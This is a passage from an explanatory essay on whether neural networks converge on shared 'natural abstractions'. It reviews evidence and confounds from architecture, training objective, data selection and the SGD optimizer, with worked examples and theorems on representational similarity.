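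Their most useful comparison was between models that process a galaxy's image and Specformer, which processes its spectrum. For about 18,600 galaxies, they measured how many of a galaxy's ten nearest neighbours in an image model were also among its ten nearest in Specformer. After correction for chance, the overlap was between 0.50 and 1.41 percent, and the highest figure is equivalent to one shared neighbour for about every seven galaxies. It came from the largest version of AstroPTv2, which had been trained on neither everyday photographs nor captions. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the best model trained on ordinary images and text reached 1.29 percent, so the advantage is small.

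Training on galaxies made surprisingly little difference. A linear readout from the largest AstroPTv2 model explained 80 percent of the variation in the galaxies' stellar mass, and one from a model trained on ordinary images and video explained 81 percent. One possible reason is that the images had been prepared to suit models trained on ordinary photographs. Borrell and colleagues combined three bands of light into a colour picture, adjusted the brightness to show faint detail, and cropped the image around the galaxy. The masses used as ground truth also depended partly on human theory, because astronomers had inferred them by fitting model galaxies to the observed light.

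One of their results shows how selection can create a pattern. In every model, the direction for stellar mass was related to the direction for redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance. Much of that relationship arises because telescopes miss faint objects, so only bright galaxies are visible at great distances, and these tend to be massive. Most of the models had hardly seen a galaxy in training, so the pattern probably came from selection in the data used to train and test the readouts.

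In a follow-up, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of agreement carries over to physical predictions. They ran 139 comparisons using 36 models and several pairs of sky surveys. In every comparison, the two representations of the same galaxies shared more neighbours at some layer than expected by chance. The agreement disappeared when they shuffled the galaxy pairs or replaced the models' activations with random numbers.

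Duraphe and colleagues then trained linear readouts for redshift on one survey and applied them to another. Within a single survey, the readouts explained 50 percent of the variation in redshift on average. Across surveys, they all did worse than always guessing the average redshift, with a median R² of −1.43 (a perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0). The surveys differ in wavelength, sharpness, sensitivity, choice of targets and data processing. They conclude that two representations can arrange the same galaxies similarly and still need different readouts for the same physical quantity.

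This failure counts against the idea that models encode redshift in one universal form. It is much weaker evidence against a shared abstraction, because redshift was readable within each survey and the experiment didn't allow even a simple adjustment between surveys. A constant shift in a model's activity from one telescope to the other could ruin the predictions.

The successes are also limited, because when both surveys consist of images, each comparison uses a single model on two pictures of the same galaxy. Agreement in these cases shows that the model's representation is fairly stable when the instrument changes. Only the comparisons with spectra and those between different models test whether separately trained models converge.

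### The human-scale argument

*An Ontology of Representations* attributes the convergence of AI systems to three things they have in common: the physical scale of their data, the human origin of that data, and the inductive biases of the networks. On this account, a vision model and a language model both represent cars because people photograph cars and write about them.

The essay argues that even data varied enough to keep any single human perspective from dominating would still reflect human choices. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures all come from instruments that people designed, according to their theories, to measure things they considered important. For example, physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because their theory predicted the Higgs boson and the energies at which to look for it. Combining every dataset would give a fuller picture of the world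 as people measure it, which may differ from the world as it is.

The essay also argues that there may be no single set of summaries to find. It describes physics as a patchwork of theories, each with its own concepts, that don't always join smoothly. For example, ray optics predicts infinitely bright light where rays focus, and wave optics replaces the infinity with fine fringes that don't belong wholly to either theory. A model trained only on quantum simulations might therefore learn concepts that don't map onto everyday objects.

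The argument explains agreement between models trained on web data very well. It explains less well why AlphaZero shares concepts with people despite never learning from their games, or why there is agreement between different instruments. A shared distortion can make two models agree, but a camera and a spectrograph distort a galaxy's light in different ways, which should usually make agreement harder. The small overlap between images and spectra is therefore hard to attribute to the instruments, although the choice of galaxies could still contribute. In its strongest form, the argument can't be refuted, because any data people could give a machine would come from some instrument. It is testable only if it specifies a change of instrument or selection that would make the agreement disappear.

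### The reply from a shared environment

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can answer that a shared environment is the cause they propose. If two networks learn about cars because cars appear in both datasets, that is what the hypothesis predicts. They don't expect a network to form abstractions for things that leave no trace in its data.

Whether this answer works depends on what people contributed to the data. Sometimes they only choose which parts of the world to record. A network trained on their photographs then learns some of the available abstractions and misses others, which is consistent with the subset claim. In other cases people also draw the boundary between categories, as English speakers do between green and blue. Agreement on that boundary is evidence about English, so counting it as a discovery about light would be a mistake.

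Defenders can also say that human categories are part of the world, much as one player's categories became natural in the pixel game once the other player had to predict the flips. A reader of Wentworth's 2021 post made the same point about any abstraction that influential agents use, and Wentworth agreed. He added that an abstraction can become natural this way without agents. In his example, if only one tree were left in the universe, much of its DNA sequence would predict nothing far away, but with many genetically similar trees, their common sequence could be a natural abstraction. A human category such as a national border may begin as an arbitrary line on a map, but after a century the roads, prices and languages differ on either side of it, and an alien trying to predict traffic would need to know where it is.

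The point about borders is sound, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test on human data. If every category that people act on counts as natural, agreement between two language models on a human category supports the hypothesis wherever the category came from. The same reader expected human concepts to differ in what they depend on. "Tree" depends mostly on trees, whereas "justice" may depend on social instincts with a long and particular evolutionary history. A test should therefore report results for each concept separately.

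### A result that would separate the two views

The two views imply different results when a model learns from the same environment without human selection. Suppose an experimenter places cameras at random points in a region and records at random times, with no captions, labels or filtering. One network learns from these recordings, and a second network of the same design learns from photographs that people chose to take in the same region. Most random recordings will show bare ground or empty walls, so the first network may need far more data. Training should continue until both networks predict new recordings equally well.

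The experimenter then tries to read everyday concepts and matched made-up categories out of each network, using randomly recorded test images. Let g<sub>H</sub> be how much more accurate the readouts are for everyday concepts than for made-up categories in the network trained on human photographs, and let g<sub>R</sub> be the same difference in the other network. The ratio g<sub>R</sub>/g<sub>H</sub> is the share of the advantage that remains without human selection. If g<sub>H</sub> is 30 percentage points and g<sub>R</sub> is 24, the share is 0.8.

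The share should be close to 1 for concepts such as "tree" and "car" if the world is the main cause, and close to 0 if human selection is. The boundary between green and blue is a useful check on the method because it should largely vanish in either case. If it doesn't, human choices are probably still affecting the data, perhaps through the cameras' colour filters.

Repeating the experiment with sonar or infrared sensors would test the essay's claim about instruments. Trees and cars reflect sound and give off heat, so a defender of the hypothesis should expect a capable network to find them again, while a skeptic should expect the advantage of human concepts to shrink. Moving to a very different scale, such as that of molecules, would be less informative, because a network that has only seen molecules could lack the concept of a tree under either view.

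## Varying architecture and training objective

The camera experiment would compare two networks with the same architecture, which determines how their units connect, and the same objective, which is the quantity that training optimizes. Either of these design choices can make networks agree regardless of how the world is structured, so the experiment couldn't show how much of the agreement came from the design.

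### How a design can produce agreement

A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across an image. A unit in its first layer can respond only to a local pattern, such as an edge, and responds the same way wherever that pattern appears. Any two convolutional networks share this bias towards repeated local patterns, which may explain some of the agreement between them. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which lets each patch draw information from any other patch whose content is relevant, making it easier to relate distant parts of the image. Engineers partly modelled convolution on the visual cortex, so agreement between a convolutional network and a brain may also partly reflect that design.

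The training objective determines what information a network has to keep. Predicting the next word rewards a model for keeping information that changes the odds of that word. A common objective for images takes two altered copies of one photograph, perhaps cropped and recoloured, and trains the network to represent them almost identically while keeping different photographs apart. The network then has to discard the information that the alterations change. If the alterations change hues at random, the network becomes less sensitive to colour and may group red tulips with yellow ones. Two networks trained this way would seem to share an abstraction for tulips, but they might group the flowers differently if trained without the colour changes.

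### Networks that have learned nothing

The simplest control is to repeat the comparison on networks with random weights. Their representations are often similar because a wide layer of random weights roughly preserves the distances between its inputs. Two photographs with similar pixels produce similar activity within each network, so both networks reflect the same arrangement of the photographs in pixel space.

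In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) applied this control to image networks. They split each layer's activity into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. They then measured how well the activity of other networks predicted each component across 872 photographs. Most components in trained networks were specific to one network, but a few were shared by nearly all of them. Untrained networks also had shared components.

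The components shared among trained networks differed in content from those shared among untrained ones. Chen and Bonner took the 100 most widely shared components from a late layer of networks trained on different tasks. The way these components arranged a set of photographs had a correlation of 0.37 with the way written captions arranged them. For untrained networks the correlation was 0.05, and the shared components mostly recorded coarse changes in brightness across the picture.

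A better way to measure learned agreement is to remove whatever the untrained networks' activity can predict, then measure how far the trained networks agree on the rest. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one can miss learned agreement. If two networks score 0.5 both before and after training, the difference is zero, even though training may have replaced agreement about brightness with agreement about animals.

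Other controls keep some of the training. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) used five versions of one architecture: one trained to recognise objects, one to recognise scenes, one on object photographs with randomly assigned labels, one on structured noise, and one left untrained. The version with random labels is especially useful because it was trained on natural images, but its labels contain no information about which objects belong together. If it agrees with the object network as well as the scene network does, meaningful categories do not explain the agreement.

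### A crossed design

An experimenter has to train networks with every combination of architecture, objective and dataset to separate their effects. Two options for each factor make eight combinations, and five random seeds per combination make 40 networks and 780 pairs. The table gives invented average similarities for the eight kinds of pair, on a scale where chance is 0.

| | Same architecture | Different architecture |
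|---|---|---|
| Same objective, same dataset | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Same objective, different dataset | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Different objective, same dataset | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Different objective, different dataset | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The top left figure is the seed ceiling, because those pairs differ only in random seed. Changing the architecture lowers the score by 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04 in the four rows, an average of 0.05. Changing the objective lowers it by an average of 0.20, and changing the dataset lowers it by an average of 0.14.

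These drops also show how much of the variation in the table each factor accounts for. The eight scores average 0.6025, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.1244. Because the table is balanced, a factor with an average drop of e accounts for 2e² of that total. That is 0.005 for architecture, 0.080 for the objective and 0.039 for the dataset, or about 4, 64 and 32 percent. The remaining 0.1 percent comes from interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Real interactions may be larger. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) cites earlier research in which similarity was greater when datasets or tasks overlapped, especially when both did.

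The percentages depend on which options the experimenter picks. Architecture would look unimportant if the two options were slightly different transformers, and so would the objective if the two objectives were nearly identical. The most important figure for the natural abstraction hypothesis is the score of 0.41, about half the seed ceiling, for pairs that differ in all three respects. None of the three factors can explain this score unless its two options have something in common. The experimenter should compare the score with that of untrained networks of the two architectures. The networks also share a training algorithm, which could produce agreement by itself.

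An approach that takes less compute is to collect existing models and compare pairs that share a design choice with pairs that don't, as *MOSAIC* (2026) does for networks that analyse tissue samples. But design choices tend to occur together in published models. If every model trained on captions also used the largest datasets, nobody could tell whether the captions or the dataset size made those models alike.

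### What happens when vision networks vary

In *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (2021), Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared 72 vision networks by how well their activity predicted brain scans from 16 regions of the human visual system. Even a difference as large as whether a network used convolution mattered very little, but the training task had a clear effect. According to Ciernik and colleagues, later work by Conwell's group found that training data may influence the similarity between models more than architecture or objective does.

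Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured the CKA of every pair of 64 published vision models on 23 image collections. They tested whether the pairs most alike on one collection were also most alike on another. The pairs' CKA values on different collections had an average correlation of 0.76. The correlation was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest for comparisons between models trained on captions and models trained on category labels. Architecture and size affected it much less than training objective did.

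Ciernik and colleagues measured how consistent the similarity between models was across collections, rather than how high it was. Models trained on captions were the most similar to one another, but self-supervised models had the most consistent pattern of similarity. The researchers acknowledge that objective and data are heavily confounded in their sample. No caption model had trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and only caption models had trained on the largest datasets. As a check, they picked six models that paired each of the three kinds of objective with the same two architectures. The pattern held, which makes architecture and size unlikely explanations, but the training data still differed.

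One result from Ciernik and colleagues is a problem for the strong view that good performance requires one particular representation. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. On narrower datasets, such as flowers or pets, accurate models nearly always had similar ones. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs offer more cues, such as backgrounds, so models can succeed in more ways. A defender of the subset claim could reply that the models learned different subsets of the same set of abstractions, but would need to show that this set is limited.

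Chen and Bonner's main experiments varied one factor at a time. One set contained 19 architectures trained to classify ImageNet, and another contained nine copies of one architecture trained on different tasks, including solving jigsaw puzzles and detecting rotations. In both sets, brain activity best predicted the components that recurred across networks. The rank correlation between recurrence and predictability was 0.65 across architectures and 0.68 across tasks. These correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.32, respectively, after they accounted for the tendency of large components to score well on both measures.

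These results suggest that neither convolution nor any one task is necessary for the shared components. They are also fairly good evidence that the networks have a small set of components in common, because reducing each network to its five or ten most widely shared components barely changed its similarity to the visual cortex. But the main experiments used networks trained on similar images, though a preliminary comparison of networks trained on different kinds of photographs, including faces and places, also found shared components. Chen and Bonner point out that a set of networks could all learn something useless, such as the number of red pixels, and it would count as universal within that set.

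Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, came closer to a controlled design by training eight versions of one self-supervised transformer, DINOv3. They measured how well a linear map from each network's activity predicted brain activity in people viewing the same photographs. In the largest network, with seven billion parameters, the average correlation rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and reached half its final value after about 2 percent of training.

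Four smaller versions, ranging from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, scored 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107, so making a network about fifty times larger raised its score by only about 11 percent. The largest network's 0.09 is below all four, so either the averages aren't comparable or the benefit of size doesn't continue up to the largest network. Raugel and colleagues also trained three networks of the same size, one each on ordinary photographs, satellite images and microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on ordinary photographs scored highest.

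Raugel and colleagues conclude that model size, training and image type interact. But they varied model size only on ordinary photographs and image type at only one model size, so their design can show how each interacts with the length of training, but not how they interact with each other. They also used only one training objective and one family of architectures.

Two networks can predict brain activity about equally well without processing images in the same way, because the linear map can reweight a network's features for each part of the brain. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) found that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and training data could have similar brain scores even when their intermediate layers were organized in drastically different ways.

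### Language models with and without attention

Most language models are transformers that predict the next word, so there is less variety to study. State-space models, the main alternative, process text in order and keep a fixed-size summary of earlier words, whereas a transformer can access every earlier word. In 2024 Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared a small transformer with Mamba, a state-space model, by training sparse autoencoders on both and matching features that were active on the same text. Most features had a similar counterpart in the other model.

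Both models also had a mechanism for continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, though Mamba's version oddly stored information about each word at the position of the next word. The similarities between the models are good evidence that attention isn't the source of most of their shared features. They don't show whether those features come from the world, the training objective, or the data, since both models learned to predict the next word on the same collection of text.

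*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compares a more varied group of 30 models statistically, using ten properties of each pair, including size, depth, objective and amount of training data, to predict the similarity of all 435 pairs. Pairs were more similar when even the model with less training data, in either text or images, had seen a lot. The paper attributes this to less noise in both representations. This fits the hypothesis, but the 435 pairs come from only 30 models, and models with more data often differ in other ways.

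### The grid-cell dispute

Grid cells, discovered in rats in 2005, are neurons that fire when an animal reaches any of the evenly spaced points of a triangular grid across the floor. In 2018 two groups, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei at Columbia and Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind, trained networks to track position from speed and direction. Both reported units with grid-like patterns. This looked like striking evidence for convergence, because evolution and machine learning seemed to have produced the same unusual solution to the same problem.

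In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this interpretation in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained thousands of networks with different architectures and settings. Nearly all learned to track position, but few developed grid cells. The outcome depended mostly on how the network had to report its position during training. Grids generally did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates or a set of simple bumps of activity centred on different places. They appeared when the researchers surrounded each bump with a trough and chose a suitable width.

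An earlier theory by Ben Sorscher and colleagues explains why. Bumps with troughs contain one especially strong wavelength, and a network that has to reproduce many of them does best with units that vary at that wavelength. If the units' activity can't be negative, the best patterns combine three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which gives a triangular grid. The researchers' choice of target therefore sets the grid's spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the targets were unlike the neurons they were meant to imitate, called place cells, and that grids disappeared with more realistic targets.

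Sorscher and colleagues replied that grids appear reliably under the conditions their theory specifies and not under others. They argued that it is misleading to call grids fragile based on a search that included many settings where their theory predicts none. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that this reply concedes their main point, because if grids depend on the training target, learning to track position isn't enough to produce them. In 2023 they obtained grid cells without place-cell targets by training networks on objectives designed to make the code for position efficient.

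Both sides can be right about the networks. Grids may be an efficient way to encode position under certain constraints, and brains may be subject to those constraints. But the original result is weak evidence that any system that learns to navigate will develop grids. A researcher can adjust the settings until a network resembles the brain and then present the resemblance as a discovery. To guard against this, an experimenter should treat the format of the target as another factor in the crossed design and report how often the pattern appears across all the networks trained.

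### When equal predictions force equal representations

Sometimes mathematics guarantees agreement. Many classifiers and language models finish in the same way. They turn an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and compare it with another list, g(y), for each possible output y. The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ<sub>y′</sub> exp(f(x) · g(y′)).

In 2021 Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues showed that if two such models assign exactly the same probabilities, then f(x) = A f′(x), where f′ is the second model's representation and A is a fixed, invertible matrix. A linear readout can therefore extract the same information from either model's final representation. The theorem requires both models to use all M dimensions, which is easy for a language model with far more possible words than dimensions.

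The proof is short. Pick one output, y<sub>0</sub>, as a reference. Then

log p(y | x) − log p(y<sub>0</sub> | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y<sub>0</sub>)).

For M outputs y other than y<sub>0</sub>, the differences g(y) − g(y<sub>0</sub>) form the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences form L′. Equal predictions mean that L<sup>⊤</sup>f(x) = L′<sup>⊤</sup>f′(x) for every input x. If the columns of L are linearly independent, L<sup>⊤</sup> can be inverted, so f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (L<sup>⊤</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>L′<sup>⊤</sup> doesn't depend on x.

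Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar representations. In a two-dimensional version of its construction, one network arranges six classes evenly around a circle in the order cat, dog, fox, car, bus, van, and another uses the order cat, car, dog, bus, fox, van. Each f(x) has length 1 and points at the correct class, and each g(y) has length 20. Both networks then give the correct class a probability of 99.99 percent, and the average divergence between their predictions is below 0.004 bits. But cat and car are opposite each other in the first network and adjacent in the second, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other, because linear maps keep opposite directions opposite.

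Making g(y) longer brings the predictions arbitrarily close together without changing either arrangement. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial differences between real networks that classified a standard set of small images about equally well, though in artificial tests wider networks had more similar representations. They define a stricter distance between predictions, which also accounts for differences among very small probabilities, and prove that closeness on this measure guarantees similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* derives a related guarantee from logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

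The exact theorem holds for any data. Even if the probabilities were random and the world had no compact summaries, two models that matched them perfectly would still have linearly related representations. A linear match between the final layers of two such models is therefore no evidence for natural abstractions. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers or models with different objectives, so agreement there still needs an explanation.

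The theorem also doesn't specify which linear map connects the two models, so it would hold even if one model kept the gear's properties separate and the other mixed them. If researchers found that individual features in one model usually matched individual features in the other, the discreteness claim could help explain this match. They would first have to check that the training algorithm doesn't favour the same separate features regardless of the data.

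## When the training algorithm itself produces agreement

Nearly all the networks compared so far learned by some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD draws a small random batch of training examples and works out how the error on that batch would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

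θ ← θ − η∇ℓ<sub>B</sub>(θ).

Here θ is the full list of weights, ℓ<sub>B</sub> is the error on the batch, ∇ℓ<sub>B</sub> is its gradient (its rate of change with respect to each weight) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Many solutions fit the data equally well. If SGD tends to reach the same kind of solution, networks can agree because of the algorithm, whatever the world is like.

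### Different ways to copy an input

Consider a network with two linear layers, W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>x, that has to output its input unchanged. It makes no errors if both layers are the identity matrix. It also makes none if W<sub>1</sub> = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and W<sub>2</sub> = diag(0.5, 2), which undoes this.

Their hidden layers differ, though. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the table of inner products between hidden representations is diag(1, 1) in the first network and diag(4, 0.25) in the second. The similarity of the two tables (linear CKA without subtracting averages) is

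(1 × 4 + 1 × 0.25) / (√2 × √16.0625) = 0.75.

A third perfect network could halve the first coordinate and double the second. Its similarity to the second network is only 0.12.

W<sub>1</sub> can be any invertible matrix A, as long as W<sub>2</sub> is its inverse. The inner products match those of the identity, up to scale, only if A is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a constant. With 100 coordinates, A has 10,000 free parameters, but a scaled rotation or reflection has only 4,951, so a zero-error solution picked at random would almost never match.

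Networks can score low here even if they learned the same abstractions. A linear readout can recover both coordinates from any of them, and the three networks above also keep the coordinates separate. Those three differ only in how strongly they represent each coordinate.

### A hidden penalty on large gradients

The error gives SGD no reason to prefer one of these solutions, but the finite size of its steps does. An idealised version called gradient flow moves the weights continuously downhill on the average error L. SGD jumps instead, using a different random batch each time. To a first approximation, its path follows gradient flow on a slightly different quantity:

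F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) E‖∇ℓ<sub>B</sub>(θ)‖².

The extra term is the average squared length of the batch gradient, so SGD behaves as if it slightly penalized large gradients.

If the training labels are exact, this penalty is zero for every perfect copying network, because no example has an error to correct. With noisy labels, even the best possible network keeps receiving random corrections whose size depends on its weights. In *Learning the identity* (2026), Arditi, Xie and colleagues calculated the penalty for the copying task with equal, independent noise on each label. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the two layers, which is 4 for the identity solution and 8.5 for diag(2, 0.5).

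In their simulations, SGD quickly reached the set of best solutions and then drifted slowly along it towards a smaller penalty. With 16 coordinates, the layers ended up close to pure rotations in all 16 runs of two million steps each.

### From balanced layers to identical representations

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, use this penalty to prove that some quite different networks must learn the same representation. Their argument begins with a single hidden neuron. Multiplying its incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged, but it changes the average squared gradients of the incoming and outgoing weights from a and b to a/c² and bc². Their sum is smallest when c⁴ = a/b, which makes the two equal.

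In the diag(2, 0.5) network, the first neuron has a = 0.25 and b = 4 (in the same units), so the best c is 0.5. The incoming weight falls from 2 to 1 and the outgoing weight rises from 0.5 to 1. The same calculation for the second neuron returns the network to the identity solution.

Applying the argument to mixtures of neurons gives a stronger condition for linear networks. If h is the activity of a hidden layer, then

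E[hh<sup>⊤</sup>] ∝ E[(∇<sub>h</sub>ℓ)(∇<sub>h</sub>ℓ)<sup>⊤</sup>].

The activity has to vary most in the directions where the error signal varies most, and in the same proportions.

The theorem concerns two linear networks that may differ in depth and width. Each sits between two fixed, invertible matrices, which represent the rest of a larger network. Each also receives the inputs through its own invertible transformation Z, so that the two networks have different views of the same data, such as an image and its caption. Both learn to predict labels of the form y = Vx + ε, where V is the true map and ε is random noise.

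Fitting the data determines the product of all the layers, and the balance condition determines how to divide that product between them. When Ziyin and Chuang solve the two conditions together, the fixed matrices and Z cancel out:

h(x) = cRS<sup>1/2</sup>EΣ<sub>x</sub><sup>−1/2</sup>x.

S and E come from the singular value decomposition of Σ<sub>ε</sub><sup>1/2</sup>VΣ<sub>x</sub><sup>1/2</sup>, where Σ<sub>x</sub> and Σ<sub>ε</sub> describe how the inputs and the noise vary. Only the scale c and the rotation R can differ between layers or networks. Any hidden layer of one network therefore matches any hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale, so their similarity is exactly 1, even though almost all zero-error solutions lack this property.

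The shared representation depends on the data through V, Σ<sub>x</sub> and Σ<sub>ε</sub>, but the theorem holds for any V, including a matrix of random numbers with no compact summary. Two networks covered by the theorem would agree perfectly whether or not natural abstractions exist, so their agreement is not evidence for the hypothesis.

Some of the agreement between networks also reflects only noise. Arditi and colleagues found that if one label in the copying task has 16 times the noise variance of another, the first layer represents the noisier coordinate twice as strongly. With two coordinates, such a network would have a similarity of 0.86 to one trained with equal noise, although both copy their inputs perfectly.

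### Six exceptions

Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions under which the result fails. One is weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises the sum of squared weights. In the copying task with equal noise, weight decay and the gradient penalty both favour rotations. They favour different solutions when networks see different views of the data.

Suppose one network receives inputs with the first coordinate multiplied by 4 and the second divided by 4, and its two layers have to undo this distortion. With slight weight decay and no gradient penalty, each layer halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The hidden layer therefore still has the first coordinate doubled and the second halved, and its similarity to that of a network with ordinary inputs is 0.75. Under the gradient penalty alone, the first layer would undo the whole distortion. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin,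 Xu and Chuang, 2025), which first gave the theorem, shows that training with both penalties leads to a compromise between balanced gradients and balanced weights.

The result also fails under gradient flow, which has no gradient penalty. During gradient flow, the matrix W<sub>2</sub><sup>⊤</sup>W<sub>2</sub> − W<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub><sup>⊤</sup> stays constant. It is zero for the identity solution and diag(−3.75, 3.75) for the diag(2, 0.5) solution, so gradient flow can't move from one to the other, and the final representation depends on the starting weights. Real training with a very small learning rate may behave similarly if it stops before the slow drift has much effect.

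The remaining exceptions are:

- **Different labels.** Transforming one network's targets changes its representation, even though transforming its inputs doesn't.
- **Incomplete training.** A network can get stuck at a point where it has learned only part of the map.
- **Unshared features.** Each network's inputs may contain something relevant that the other never sees, as in Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' experiments with artificial data.
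- **Instability.** The preferred solution may lie where the error surface curves too steeply for SGD to settle at the chosen learning rate.

Because of the exception for labels, the theorem can't by itself explain agreement between a vision model and a language model, which differ in their targets as well as their inputs.

The proof also assumes linear layers and label noise that doesn't depend on the input. Real data often violate the second assumption, since a blurred photograph is harder to label than a sharp one and some words are much easier to predict than others. The theorem also describes the solution with the smallest penalty but doesn't prove that SGD reaches it. Arditi and colleagues found that the predicted and learned solutions sometimes differ even in linear networks, and they leave momentum and adaptive optimizers as open problems.

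### Optimizers in nonlinear networks

Some evidence suggests that the effect extends further. Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits. Every layer of one network came to align closely with every layer of the other, in both linear and nonlinear networks. They also found positive alignment between two published vision transformers, but this is much weaker evidence because the transformers share a design and a dataset.

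Changing the optimizer alone can change the representation. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained a small network on three digit-recognition tasks in turn, using SGD, AdamW or Shampoo. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how weights affect one another. From the same starting weights, Shampoo produced a representation that occupied fewer dimensions.

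Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, report a difference between optimizers that rotation can't explain. They trained networks to label images with concepts, but the training data gave only the results of logical rules applied to those concepts. In ordinary training, SGD and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, produced different sets of concept labels to explain the same results. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that the data allowed several consistent sets of labels, and that richer data would have ruled most of them out.

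### The evolved skull

The two skull networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, are a more visible case. The evolved one comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which of 15 candidates would parent the next generation. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so one can also picture any hidden neuron's activity by colouring each pixel according to how active the neuron is there.

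The researchers converted the evolved skull network into an equivalent layered one. They then gave the same layers new random weights and trained them by gradient descent until the output matched that of the evolved network. Left-right symmetry appears early in the evolved network and persists through its layers, but in the trained network it appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture meaninglessly. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

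The trained network is unlikely to contain the same features in rotated form. Kumar and colleagues looked at its main directions of variation and changed its weights in random directions, and it still seemed disorganised.

Gradient descent is less clearly the cause. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target and may have preferred symmetrical pictures, whereas gradient descent had to match one image. In an earlier experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, the same evolutionary algorithm produced much more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a fixed Picbreeder image without human guidance. The goal and the human selection may therefore matter more than the optimizer.

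A network's wiring also affects its internal features. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse connections of an evolved network, reset its other weights and retrained it by gradient descent. Some of the internal features became symmetrical, though the result was fragile. Well-organised features were most common at a depth that differed from picture to picture.

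In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) obtained more regular features from gradient descent by penalising a network for any activity that a second, small network couldn't compress and reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had much more orderly internal patterns. On a modular arithmetic task, the fastest version of the method reduced the training needed to generalise by a factor of about 12. So gradient descent can reach such representations, although it apparently needs an addition such as this penalty.

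The difference between the two kinds of network also affects later learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly retrained networks on part of a picture and found that the evolved networks preserved the rest much better. But they point out that several well-organised representations can usually fit the same data. Between −1 and 1, for example, the function |x| is identical to part of a repeating triangular wave. Data from outside that range would distinguish the two, but Lehman and Stanley think there may sometimes be no single best representation.

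The skull result is consistent with Ziyin and Chuang's theorem. Training used every pixel at every step and had exact labels, so there was no noise to push the network towards a shared solution.

### The reply from local selection

Wentworth tentatively limited the hypothesis to systems produced by local selection pressures, such as networks trained by SGD, partly because local search can't reach every useful structure. A defender can therefore argue that the optimizer's biases are part of the hypothesis rather than a confound.

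This reply is fair if all local search shares the preference, since evolution also works by small changes. It is less convincing if the preference is specific to one algorithm. For example, Arditi and colleagues rewrote each adjustable weight matrix in their copying network as a product of two matrices. The network could still represent the same functions, but SGD now shrank all of these weights to zero, which it hadn't done before. We have little reason to expect brains to share a preference that depends on how a programmer writes down the weights.

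The reply also leaves out the first half of the hypothesis, that the world allows compact summaries. Agreement that would occur even for a random map supports only the second half, that different systems learn these summaries. The distinction matters to anybody who hopes that the next gradient-trained model will share concepts with people, though it may not matter to somebody who only wants to know whether that model will resemble the last one.

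The skull example is also harder to dismiss for defenders who rely on local selection. Picbreeder's users chose among mutated copies of earlier networks, so both skull networks arguably came from local selection. Defenders can still argue that the selection pressures differed, or that drawing one picture is too narrow a task.

### A test with unlike optimizers

To test whether the training algorithm produces the agreement, an experimenter can solve the same task with optimizers that differ as much as possible, keeping the architecture, data, objective and starting weights fixed where possible. Replacing SGD with Adam is a start, but both follow gradients in small steps.

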